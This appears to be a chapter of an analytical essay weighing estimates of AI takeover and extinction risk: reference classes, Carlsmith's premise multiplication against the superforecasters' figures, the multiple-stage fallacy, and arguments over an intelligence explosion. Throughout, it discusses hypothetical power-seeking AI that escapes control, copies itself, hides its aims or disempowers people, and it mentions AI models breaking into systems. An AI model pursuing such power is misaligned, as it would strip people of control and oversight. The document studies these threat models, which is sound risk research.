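The lowest base rates come from comparing AI with other things that might kill everyone, such as asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics and nuclear war. Freitas-Groff's estimates for these threats average about 0.005 percent over fifty years, and the highest is 0.056 percent. The comparison relies on how hard it is to kill everyone, which participants with low estimates in the 2022 tournament also stressed.

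Freitas-Groff thinks this class gives too low an estimate for AI, because a disaster without a purpose, such as an asteroid strike, will probably miss someone, whereas a system with a reason to kill people could go back for the survivors. On the other hand, scientists have shown in some detail how an asteroid could cause a mass extinction, and the case that AI could do so is more speculative.

Comparing AI to the arrival of a more capable species is much more worrying. Bostrom points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves, and argues that humanity's fate could similarly depend on a superintelligence. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after humans reached them. If AI is to humans as humans were to the megafauna, the base rate for extinction is about 50 percent.

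Humans, however, are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. The figure therefore falls from 50 percent for humans alone to about 6 percent when averaged over all eight, and to 0.1 percent when averaged over the roughly 450 species of primate. Which figure applies depends on whether AI will be like a human, a typical ape or a typical primate. Carlsmith similarly argues that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on them. Superior intelligence has transformed the world only once, and nobody knows exactly how much intelligence that took.

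The record of how other species have fared alongside humans seems less reassuring about takeover than about extinction. Most mammal species have survived the rise of humans so far, but people now use about half of the world's land, and gorillas have no control over what happens to their forests. Less capable species may normally survive without having any control.

The analogy fails in at least one important way, because mammoths did not design humans. People choose how to train AI systems, can test them before release and can decide not to build them. This advantage matters much more if developers can reliably give a machine the goals they intend.

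Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of extinction within fifty years of superhuman AI show how far apart the classes are:

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other extinction threats | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Inventions once feared as deadly | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Newly capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |

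The arithmetic and geometric means differ because the geometric mean gives very low estimates much more influence. For 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean about 0.1 percent. Freitas-Groff's overall average for extinction by 2070 is about 4 percent using the arithmetic mean and 0.03 percent using the geometric mean. Someone could therefore go from worried to sceptical about AI risk just by changing the averaging method.

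The document also gives figures for "takeover", with means between 16 and 26 percent, but these are mostly shares of the world's resources that AI might come to control, not probabilities that it will seize control against people's wishes. The figures are consistent with a future in which AI systems run a quarter of the economy under human direction.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps proposing the class that favors its view. Freitas-Groff replies that comparing reference classes still shows what a person has to believe to reach a given estimate. An estimate far below one percent is easy to defend for someone who thinks AI resembles an asteroid, but hard for someone who thinks it resembles the first humans.

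### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue from how powerful technologies have spread in the past rather than from how often disasters have happened. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they conclude that AI will probably change the world over decades, which leaves people time to adapt. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, not something like a separate species. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they compare it to electricity and the internet.

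Their argument depends on separating four stages that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. Different factors limit how fast each stage can go, and a breakthrough in invention does not remove the limits on the later stages.

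Electricity is their main example. A factory owner could replace a steam engine with an electric motor fairly quickly, but gained little. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the flow of work, with small motors wherever they needed power, and retrained their workers. This took about forty years. Narayanan's 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, gives the example of medicine. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but clinical trials can require thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years.

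This would make takeover less likely because society would have many chances to notice trouble. Hospitals, banks and armies would hand over tasks one at a time, see what went wrong and change the rules before handing over more. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. On this view, a very capable system can't do much harm if nobody has connected it to anything important.

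In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome and say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They could be right about the median even if a much worse outcome had a ten percent chance. To get from slow change to a probability of takeover below one percent, a forecaster also needs a reason to think that exceptions are very rare.

Their position in 2026 is much the same, but they state more clearly when it would fail. Narayanan said in July that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems improving themselves. The earlier guide had already conceded that the whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved such self-improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed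 of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than those abilities will. Refuting them would therefore take evidence that the later stages were speeding up too, not just news of a more capable model.

### How fast people take up AI

Consumers have taken up AI very quickly. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. The 2025 guide treats this figure as misleading, because curious people will try a free website once, and reports that the number had only doubled a year later. Growth has since picked up. ChatGPT passed 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI counted 1.2 billion across its products in September 2026.

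The guide argues more convincingly that access to a tool doesn't mean people change how they work. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. According to slides that Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference, about 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These figures are from 2024 and 2025, and use at work has grown since then, though more slowly than the number of people with a chatbot on their phone.

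Narayanan said in July 2026 that there was still a huge gap between what people in various occupations could use AI for and what they did with it. One likely reason is that AI systems are unreliable. A system that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks might always succeed on the same 70 percent, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30 percent of the time on every task, which would make it almost useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

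Employment has also changed less than many people expected. About ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would almost disappear within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their number has grown. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about work. Their argument is that economic growth in the United States has been average, unemployment is below five percent, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that looked easy to automate.

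These figures support the claim that the economy as a whole adapts slowly, but the average matters less for takeover than for jobs, because slow adoption in hospitals does not make a laboratory full of AI agents any safer. Narayanan acknowledges that AI has advanced fastest in software engineering and AI research, which are also the fields where an AI system would find the code, computers and security weaknesses it might need to escape human control.

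### Technology that acts on its own

Kapoor and Narayanan's case about safety rests only partly on slow adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their reply to Thompson, they accept that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. A criminal can use AI to attack a hospital's computers tonight, even if the hospital needs years to introduce AI into its wards. Their optimism about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how much society invests in recovering from attacks.

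The argument has the same gap when an AI system tries to gain power on its own initiative. Slow adoption is an obstacle if the system needs people to hand it power, but a system that can steal money, copy itself or break into other computers does not have to wait for adoption. In 2026, as the previous section described, AI models broke into other organisations' systems, although people had disabled some of the safeguards.

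Many critics think this ability to act makes older technologies a poor guide. Steam engines and power stations never made plans or hid what they were doing. They also spread at a human pace because people had to do all the installation, whereas AI systems may eventually do much of their own integration into companies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that a change can be slow and still differ in kind from anything earlier technologies brought about. A post titled *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* questions whether "normal" describes a future Narayanan can imagine, in which chief executives leave most of their big decisions to AI. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark predicts that a class of technology that "has never existed before" could arrive within two years.

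A lack of precedent weakens the historical evidence on both sides, since the slow spread of electric motors in factories and the extinction of the mammoths both become less reliable guides to AI. It does not by itself make something dangerous, as electricity had no close precedent either. Someone who discards history altogether has to rely on arguments about how AI systems work, and the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study trusted those even less than history.

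The nearest technological precedent may be the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone choosing to install it. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a time they completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Teenagers could bring down major websites. Defenders then caught up by fixing software faster, testing it automatically and paying people who reported flaws, all without restricting access to computers. This precedent is encouraging, but a worm relied on its human author to study each repair and invent a way around it, and an AI system might be able to do that itself.

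## Multiplying the steps of a takeover story

A forecaster who distrusts comparisons with the past can instead list the steps that a takeover would require, estimate the probability of each and multiply. Many low estimates come from this method. It rests on the chain rule, a theorem of probability that neither side disputes:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

For example, the probability of drawing three aces in a row from a shuffled pack is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50, or about 0.02 percent. The second fraction is 3/51 because the first draw removed an ace. Similarly, someone estimating a later step of a takeover has to suppose that all the earlier steps have happened and ask what the world would then be like.

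A probability can't be greater than one, so adding a premise never raises the product. Six premises at 50 percent each give 1.6 percent, and ten give less than 0.1 percent. A person can therefore think takeover very unlikely without thinking any single premise unlikely.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith used six premises to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave a 65 percent chance that building capable, goal-directed systems would become possible and affordable. If it did, he thought there was an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to build them. He left the other 20 percent mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised programs could do the same work.

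He thought there was only a 40 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still looked attractive to use. Developers might make a lot of progress, he thought, by training systems against any power-seeking they could observe, and testing would reveal many problems in advance. He gave a 65 percent chance that power-seeking would then do more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He thought smaller failures would probably serve as warnings, but he was pessimistic about international cooperation. He gave a 40 percent chance that the damage would grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, and a 95 percent chance that this would be an existential catastrophe.

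0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The result is about 5 percent. Leaving out the last premise gives 5.4 percent for the takeover itself.

When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he did not publish new figures for the premises at the time.

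*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) reports superforecasters' estimates for the same premises, which the forecasting company Good Judgment collected. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's original figures.

| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
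| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Power-seeking does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly everyone is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product of all six** | 5% | 0.2% |
| **Takeover (first five)** | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| **Takeover, if the first two come true** | 10% | 0.7% |

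The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that such systems would be feasible and that safe ones would be hard to build. Their estimate is low because they expected people to contain the damage. Companies now compete to sell AI agents, so the premise about incentives looks more likely to be true than it did in 2021. But even if such systems were certain to arrive and everyone wanted to build them, the probability of takeover would still be below one percent using the superforecasters' numbers, and about 10 percent using Carlsmith's.

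Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments did not persuade him, and he thought that whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe was largely an ethical question, on which forecasters have no special authority.

### How moderate doubts add up

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reaches a low estimate in five steps. The commenter gives a 95 percent chance that somebody will achieve AGI and a 65 percent chance that people will build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy. The remaining steps are a 20 percent chance that alignment fails in such agents, a 50 percent chance that the misaligned ones can take over, and a 15 percent chance that no well-behaved AI can stop them.

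0.95 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.15 ≈ 0.009

None of these numbers is extreme, but together they put takeover at about 1 percent.

Small disagreements also multiply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, agreed with him about incentives, the difficulty of building safe systems and the chance of very costly failures. But he put the chance of feasibility by 2070 at 25 percent rather than 65 percent, of permanent disempowerment at 20 percent rather than 40 percent, and of that being a catastrophe at 50 percent rather than 95 percent. These differences, by factors of 2.6, 2 and 1.9, cut the total from 5 percent to 0.5 percent.

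Other reviewers' estimates were much further apart. The philosopher David Thorstad's was about one in five million, mainly because he gave a 0.1 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5 percent chance of permanent disempowerment. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's was 65 percent.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage and concluded that he had about a 2 percent chance of winning. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six. By Silver's estimates, he then had a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74 percent, and he won the nomination.

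The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this forecast to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his view, Silver probably judged the later stages as if Trump would still be the weak candidate Silver first took him for, when months of primary wins would have shown that Trump was strong. Yudkowsky thinks this mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than being surprised does.

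People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, especially if they have read about overconfidence. To reach the market's 74 percent, a forecaster would have needed to give roughly a 90 percent chance of winning enough delegates and then an 80 percent chance of winning at the convention, and both figures might have sounded rash. Someone who never goes above 80 percent for any stage can make almost any outcome look unlikely by adding enough stages.

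The last step in the reader's comment may contain the conditioning mistake. The reader gives only a 15 percent chance that no well-behaved AI can stop the hostile ones. But by this step alignment has already failed in powerful agents, perhaps because it is very hard, and that failure makes well-behaved AI of similar ability less likely. Raising the 15 percent to 50 percent would raise the overall estimate from about 1 percent to about 3 percent.

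The superforecasters' answers also suggest that multiplying probabilities premise by premise lowers the final estimate. When asked how likely it was that all six of Carlsmith's premises were true, they gave a median of 1 percent, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. Some of this gap may arise because the multiplied medians come from different people.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, suspects that Carlsmith's result has the same problem. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77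 percent with three steps and 69 percent with six.

Carlsmith had tried a shorter version himself, with three premises at 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is also about 5 percent. This suggests that the number of steps did not determine his answer, but the evidence is weak because he already knew the longer version's result and was used to thinking in its terms.

Yudkowsky advises against the method altogether, which goes too far. In a Facebook discussion of his argument, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that identified the first superforecasters, wrote that the project's top forecasters used the method all the time. Yudkowsky had called Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an egregious example. Kaufman replied that every number in it was conditional on the earlier steps, and he wanted to see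 more cases before anyone called the approach a fallacy. Silver's forecast is only one case, and Yudkowsky chose it because it had gone wrong.

### Premises that are true together

Suppose there are two equally probable worlds. In one, AI is very hard to control and institutions are slow, and each of four premises has a 90 percent chance of being true. In the other, things are easier and each premise has a 10 percent chance. A forecaster who doesn't know which world this is will give each premise 50 percent when considering it alone. Multiplying the four gives about 6 percent, but the correct answer is the average of the results in the two worlds:

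½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.33

The chain rule gives the same 33 percent if the forecaster applies it properly. Once the first premise turns out to be true, this is probably the dangerous world, so the probability of the second rises from 50 to 82 percent. By the same reasoning, the third gets 89 percent and the fourth 90 percent:

0.50 × 0.82 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 0.33

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model, in which humanity has several layers of protection and dies out only if all of them fail. Grossi argues that, because of how the layers relate to one another, someone with no idea how strong they are should give extinction a higher probability than the layers might at first suggest.

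How much this matters for AI depends on whether the premises have a common cause. In reply to Soares, Carlsmith suggests two possible causes, a sudden leap in AI's abilities and generally incompetent institutions. But he thinks how hard alignment is, when powerful AI arrives and how well society responds are largely separate matters. A link between the premises could even make takeover less likely. For example, if rapid progress frightened governments into adopting strict rules, the most capable AI would also face the strongest defences.

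Soares's best example is the step from AI causing a trillion dollars of damage to humans losing control. He thinks few AI systems would be capable of the first but not the second. Carlsmith had some sympathy for this view and considered raising his 40 percent estimate for that step. Doubling that estimate would double his total.

### Turning the story round

The concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought that many things had to go right for humanity to survive. Soares gives an example of multiplying the probabilities of such things, instead of those of the steps to takeover. In his example, humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research community that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, and hence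 a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe. The numbers are only an illustration, but each is moderate, like those in the reader's comment that reached 1 percent.

The forecaster Eli Lifland has a similar concern in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a reasonably stable and good state. Carlsmith's premises are framed only around how humanity might avoid a catastrophe, and Lifland worries that this framing leads people to give low estimates.

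Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, for instance, or people might prepare in less than twenty years. If humanity had a 30 percent chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its total chance would be about 46 percent, twice what Soares's multiplication gives.

The same test favours Carlsmith's chain. An AI takeover obviously requires that somebody can build a sufficiently capable system and that humans lose control, whereas Soares's conditions are guesses about what humanity needs. Reversing the story is a good way to check whether the wording has influenced an estimate, but it does not make the two chains equally convincing.

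### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith's product counts only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, so if his inputs are right, it is a lower bound on the total risk. He mentions other routes to catastrophe, such as people deploying a dangerous system by accident, or building one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases, and told Soares that he doubted they made up more than half of the risk. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, well below his overall estimate of 65 percent.

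Repeated attempts could also make the total higher. Another reader replied to the five-step comment that many companies are building many AI systems, so a disaster may be likely overall even if any one project is unlikely to cause it. If fifty projects each had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a takeover, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 39 percent. This calculation does not apply to the comment's 1 percent if that figure already covers every project. The projects would also not be independent if they used similar safety methods.

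Listing more routes to takeover can inflate a probability estimate, just as listing more premises can shrink one. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of the problem Yudkowsky identified. Ten independent routes at 1 percent each total about 10 percent, but someone who rounds each up to 5 percent gets about 40 percent. People are reluctant to assign a vivid story a probability as low as 0.1 percent, and equally reluctant to assign a dull one 99 percent.

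### Uncertainty about the inputs

Carlsmith multiplied one number for each step, although he was very unsure of most of them. In 2022, a health economist tried to account for such uncertainty by surveying 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The questions covered steps similar to Carlsmith's, but had no deadline and assumed that AGI would be invented. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied these answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

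About half of the results were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty was 50 percent or higher. Low results were common because a single low answer is enough to make a product small. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent give 1.3 percent, and a sixth step at 100 percent cannot raise it. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, and summarised the results as a best estimate of 1.6 percent.

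As with Freitas-Groff's estimates, the number depends on the kind of average. The 1.6 percent comes from the geometric mean of the odds. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6 percent, which is the better guide for someone who has to bet. Suppose a player wins only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2 percent of the time or one that lands heads 98 percent of the time. The chance of winning is either 1 percent or 49 percent, so the player should bet as if it were 25 percent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9 percent.

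Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed this kind of simulation to explain why humanity sees no sign of alien civilisations. It suits their problem because the average number of civilisations can be high even when there are probably none. For example, a one in a hundred chance of ten thousand civilisations gives an average of a hundred. But the risk of takeover is itself a probability, so averaging its possible values gives the overall risk. A one in a hundred chance that the risk is 90 percent adds 0.9 percentage points to that overall risk, even if the world is probably safe.

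The simulation also treats the answers to different questions as unrelated. Suppose Aida gives 10 percent for each of the six steps and Bjorn gives 99 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for Aida and 94 percent for Bjorn, which average 47 percent. Picking one of their answers at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6 percent. The effect was smaller in the real survey, where keeping each person's answers together raised the ordinary mean from about 9.6 percent to 17.3 percent.

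The survey is therefore poor support for an estimate near 1 percent. It is better evidence of a wide spread around the average, which means that learning more about one step could greatly change a forecast. The economist thought the most informative question was whether people could contain an AI system already trying to gain power.

### When multiplication is sound

In answering Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. These events are almost unrelated and the prediction requires all of them, so multiplying their probabilities is clearly right. If one hidden fact would make several steps likely at once, Carlsmith recommends making that fact a separate premise. A forecaster could first estimate the chance that governments will respond badly to AI, then work through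 the remaining steps separately for a good and a bad response.

Sceptics can also point to the poor record of long arguments about the future. The reader who reached about 1 percent lowered the estimate further for this reason, and because the argument resembled the thinking of doomsday cults. The poor record is a fair reason not to give the steps high probabilities. But someone who already chose moderate probabilities because the future is hard to predict should not lower the total again for the same reason. The prediction that people will notice the danger, agree on what to do and succeed also depends on a long argument about the future.

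A low estimate is least reliable when it comes from many moderate doubts, because small errors in the same direction multiply and a common cause can make several steps more likely at once. It is more reliable when it comes from one strong doubt about a step that every takeover requires, since a chain of steps can't be more probable than its least probable step. The superforecasters' estimate depends heavily on one such doubt, the 5 percent probability they give to permanent disempowerment. Replacing it with Carlsmith's 40 percent would raise their estimate for takeover from 0.5 percent to about 4 percent.

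## Doubts that machine intelligence will grow far beyond ours

The superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises mostly doubted that humans would lose control. Other sceptics doubt an earlier step. They accept that AI will keep improving but don't expect it to become vastly more intelligent than people, or at least not quickly. Much of this dispute is about the intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI ability as AI improves AI. Some philosophers use the term "singularity hypothesis" for the claim that this will happen.

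### The argument for an explosion

In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better machine than people could. The better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

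The argument only works if the improvements don't shrink too fast. Suppose a machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designers, its successor is 5 percent more intelligent than it, the next is 2.5 percent more intelligent again, and the gains keep halving. The improvements would go on forever but add up to only about 21 percent.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to close this gap with his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he claimed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important.

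Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives the most detailed version of the argument that machine intelligence will grow far beyond ours. In it, the speed at which a machine's intelligence rises equals the design effort people and machines put into it ("optimisation power") divided by the effort needed for the next unit of intelligence ("recalcitrance"). Bostrom expects design effort to grow because the machine will join in the work. He also gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Programmers might find one missing insight, the machine might absorb a whole library, or its owners might run it on more computers. He thinks the rise from human level to far beyond it would probably take between minutes and a few years.

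### The growth equation

Bostrom's ratio becomes a simple equation if effort and recalcitrance both depend on how intelligent the machine already is:

dI/dt = c × Iʳ

I is the machine's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it rises, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r measures how strongly the speed of growth depends on current intelligence. Suppose that a machine twice as intelligent does twice as much useful design work. If recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, r is 2, because the machine gets better at the work while the work gets easier. If recalcitrance rises with the square root of intelligence, r is 0.5.

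When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each takes less time, and the equation gives infinite intelligence at a definite date. In Bostrom's example, where people keep working alongside the machine, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. No real machine could be infinitely intelligent, so r would have to fall at some point, but by then the machine might be far more intelligent than we are.

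The table shows a machine whose intelligence starts at 1 and at first rises at a rate of 1 per year:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | Infinite |
| 10 years | 36 | 22,000 | – |

After six months the three columns are almost the same, so we can't learn much about r from a short run of data. Even with r at 0.5, intelligence grows 36-fold in ten years.

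An intelligence explosion requires r to stay above 1, or to stay at about 1 with a large c, while intelligence grows many times over. To reject the explosion, one only has to believe that r drops below 1 early enough. Even then, superintelligence could still arrive this century unless growth also starts slowly or hits a ceiling not far above human level.

The value of r also depends on the unit. If a machine's computing power grows exponentially, r is 1 when progress is measured in computing power, but 0 when it is measured in doublings of that power, because the number of doublings grows linearly. There is no agreed unit of machine intelligence, and many arguments about whether AI progress is "exponential" are about which unit to use.

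### Why growth might slow

David Thorstad is the reviewer who estimated the probability of Carlsmith's catastrophe at about one in five million. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the assumption that their intelligence would then grow explosively.

He first points out how strong that assumption is. Its defenders usually imagine machines hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, or as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. If intelligence grew 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years. Even if it doubled every two years, that increase would take twenty. Growth would also have to stay rapid throughout, and rapid growth often stops. In 1960 a well-known model of world population, fitted to its accelerating growth,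 predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. The population is instead somewhat more than eight billion, and its growth rate has been falling for decades.

Thorstad next argues that good ideas get harder to find, just as someone fishing in a pond catches the easiest fish first and has to work longer for each one after that. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the people working on them, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

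His main example is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but doing this took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The number doubled 21 or 22 times over that period, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before.

But the same figures can also be used to argue for an explosion, because people supplied nearly all of the research effort in those years. Suppose machines did all the research, and doubling the capacity of their chips doubled the amount they did. Each doubling would need 14 percent more work than the last, but twice as much work would go into it, so it would take only about 57 percent as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take about fourteen months and the third about eight, and the infinite series would be over in less than five years.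 In the growth equation, r would be about 1.8. If doubling the capacity raised research effort by only 10 percent, each doubling would take longer than the last and r would be below 1. The record of chip research therefore supports Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find, but whether growth explodes depends on how much extra research better machines would do.

Bottlenecks are one reason to think they would do less than the simple calculation assumes. If a machine speeds up nine-tenths of a job without limit and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the job gets at most ten times faster. Readers of a 2026 post by Kwa, a researcher at METR, discuss the same limit in AI laboratories. If researchers spend half their time on things other than coding, and their output requires both kinds of work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding can at most double it. Chip making requires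 mining materials, building factories and generating power, and it is hard to see all of these becoming thousands of times faster at once.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. Packing more transistors into a chip produces more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Any way of improving AI will meet limits like these eventually, but there is little reason to think the limits are close to human intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and neither restriction applies to a data centre.

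Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware improves. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew from 3,500 to 114 billion. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which hardly anyone believes. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

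Some of that contrast comes from how people score these tasks. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly becomes exponentially harder to beat. With only linear rating gains, chess programs overtook the best humans in the 1990s and kept improving until no human had a realistic chance against them. The figures do show that more hardware alone would not make intelligence explode on any scale like a chess rating, but the gains could still be large enough to matter.

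Thorstad replies to Chalmers that a single example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, can't show that growth would stay proportionate through many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. He accepts much of what Bostrom says about larger datasets and more hardware, but sees no reason why these improvements would produce superintelligence. Bostrom argues that machines become easier to improve as they advance, and for evidence he treats the progress of computers as steady doubling for constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteen-fold and that intelligence did not keep doubling with the hardware.

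### Where the burden of proof lies

Thorstad concludes that people should have "low credence" in the singularity hypothesis, though he gives no number. He places the burden of proof on its defenders because he thinks the growth they predict is so unusual that it had a low probability before anyone looked at the evidence. He thinks they need very good evidence that an explosion will happen, beyond showing that it is physically possible or offering a few suggestive considerations. In 2024 he thought they had not produced such evidence.

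This is fair for the claim Thorstad attacks. But a forecaster who infers a low probability of takeover from it also bears a burden of proof, because the reasons growth must eventually slow don't establish where it will slow. Stopping just above human level would also be a striking coincidence that needs explaining. And neither Carlsmith nor Grace relies on an intelligence explosion. Thorstad recognises this, and argues that a slower rise would give rivals more time to compete for power and people more time to react, so the case for catastrophe would need more argument at those later steps.

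### Intelligence as a property of the whole economy

The philosopher Magnus Vinding raises a more basic objection in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). The word "intelligence" can refer to what goes on in one head, or to the ability to achieve goals in general. Vinding argues that humanity's ability to achieve goals is spread across millions of people, tools, firms and bodies of knowledge. Nobody, however clever, could build a laptop alone. Its chips need ultrapure silicon, laser-driven machines from specialised suppliers, power stations, and schools to train engineers. Computers have helped to design better computers for decades, so the loop Good described already exists, but it depends on this whole network and has not led to an intelligence explosion.

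On this view, a machine that improved its own code would be improving only a small part of the system that makes such machines possible. An intelligence explosion, in the sense that matters, would require explosive growth across the whole economy, and many parts of an economy change slowly. The slow adoption of technology that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would then hold back the growth of AI's abilities as well as their effects.

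Vinding's argument is convincing for hardware but weaker for software. A laboratory can find a better way to train its models on the chips it already owns and copy the result to all of those chips the same day. If progress sped up at a single company while the rest of the economy grew at its usual rate, that would be evidence against the claim that the two must speed up together.

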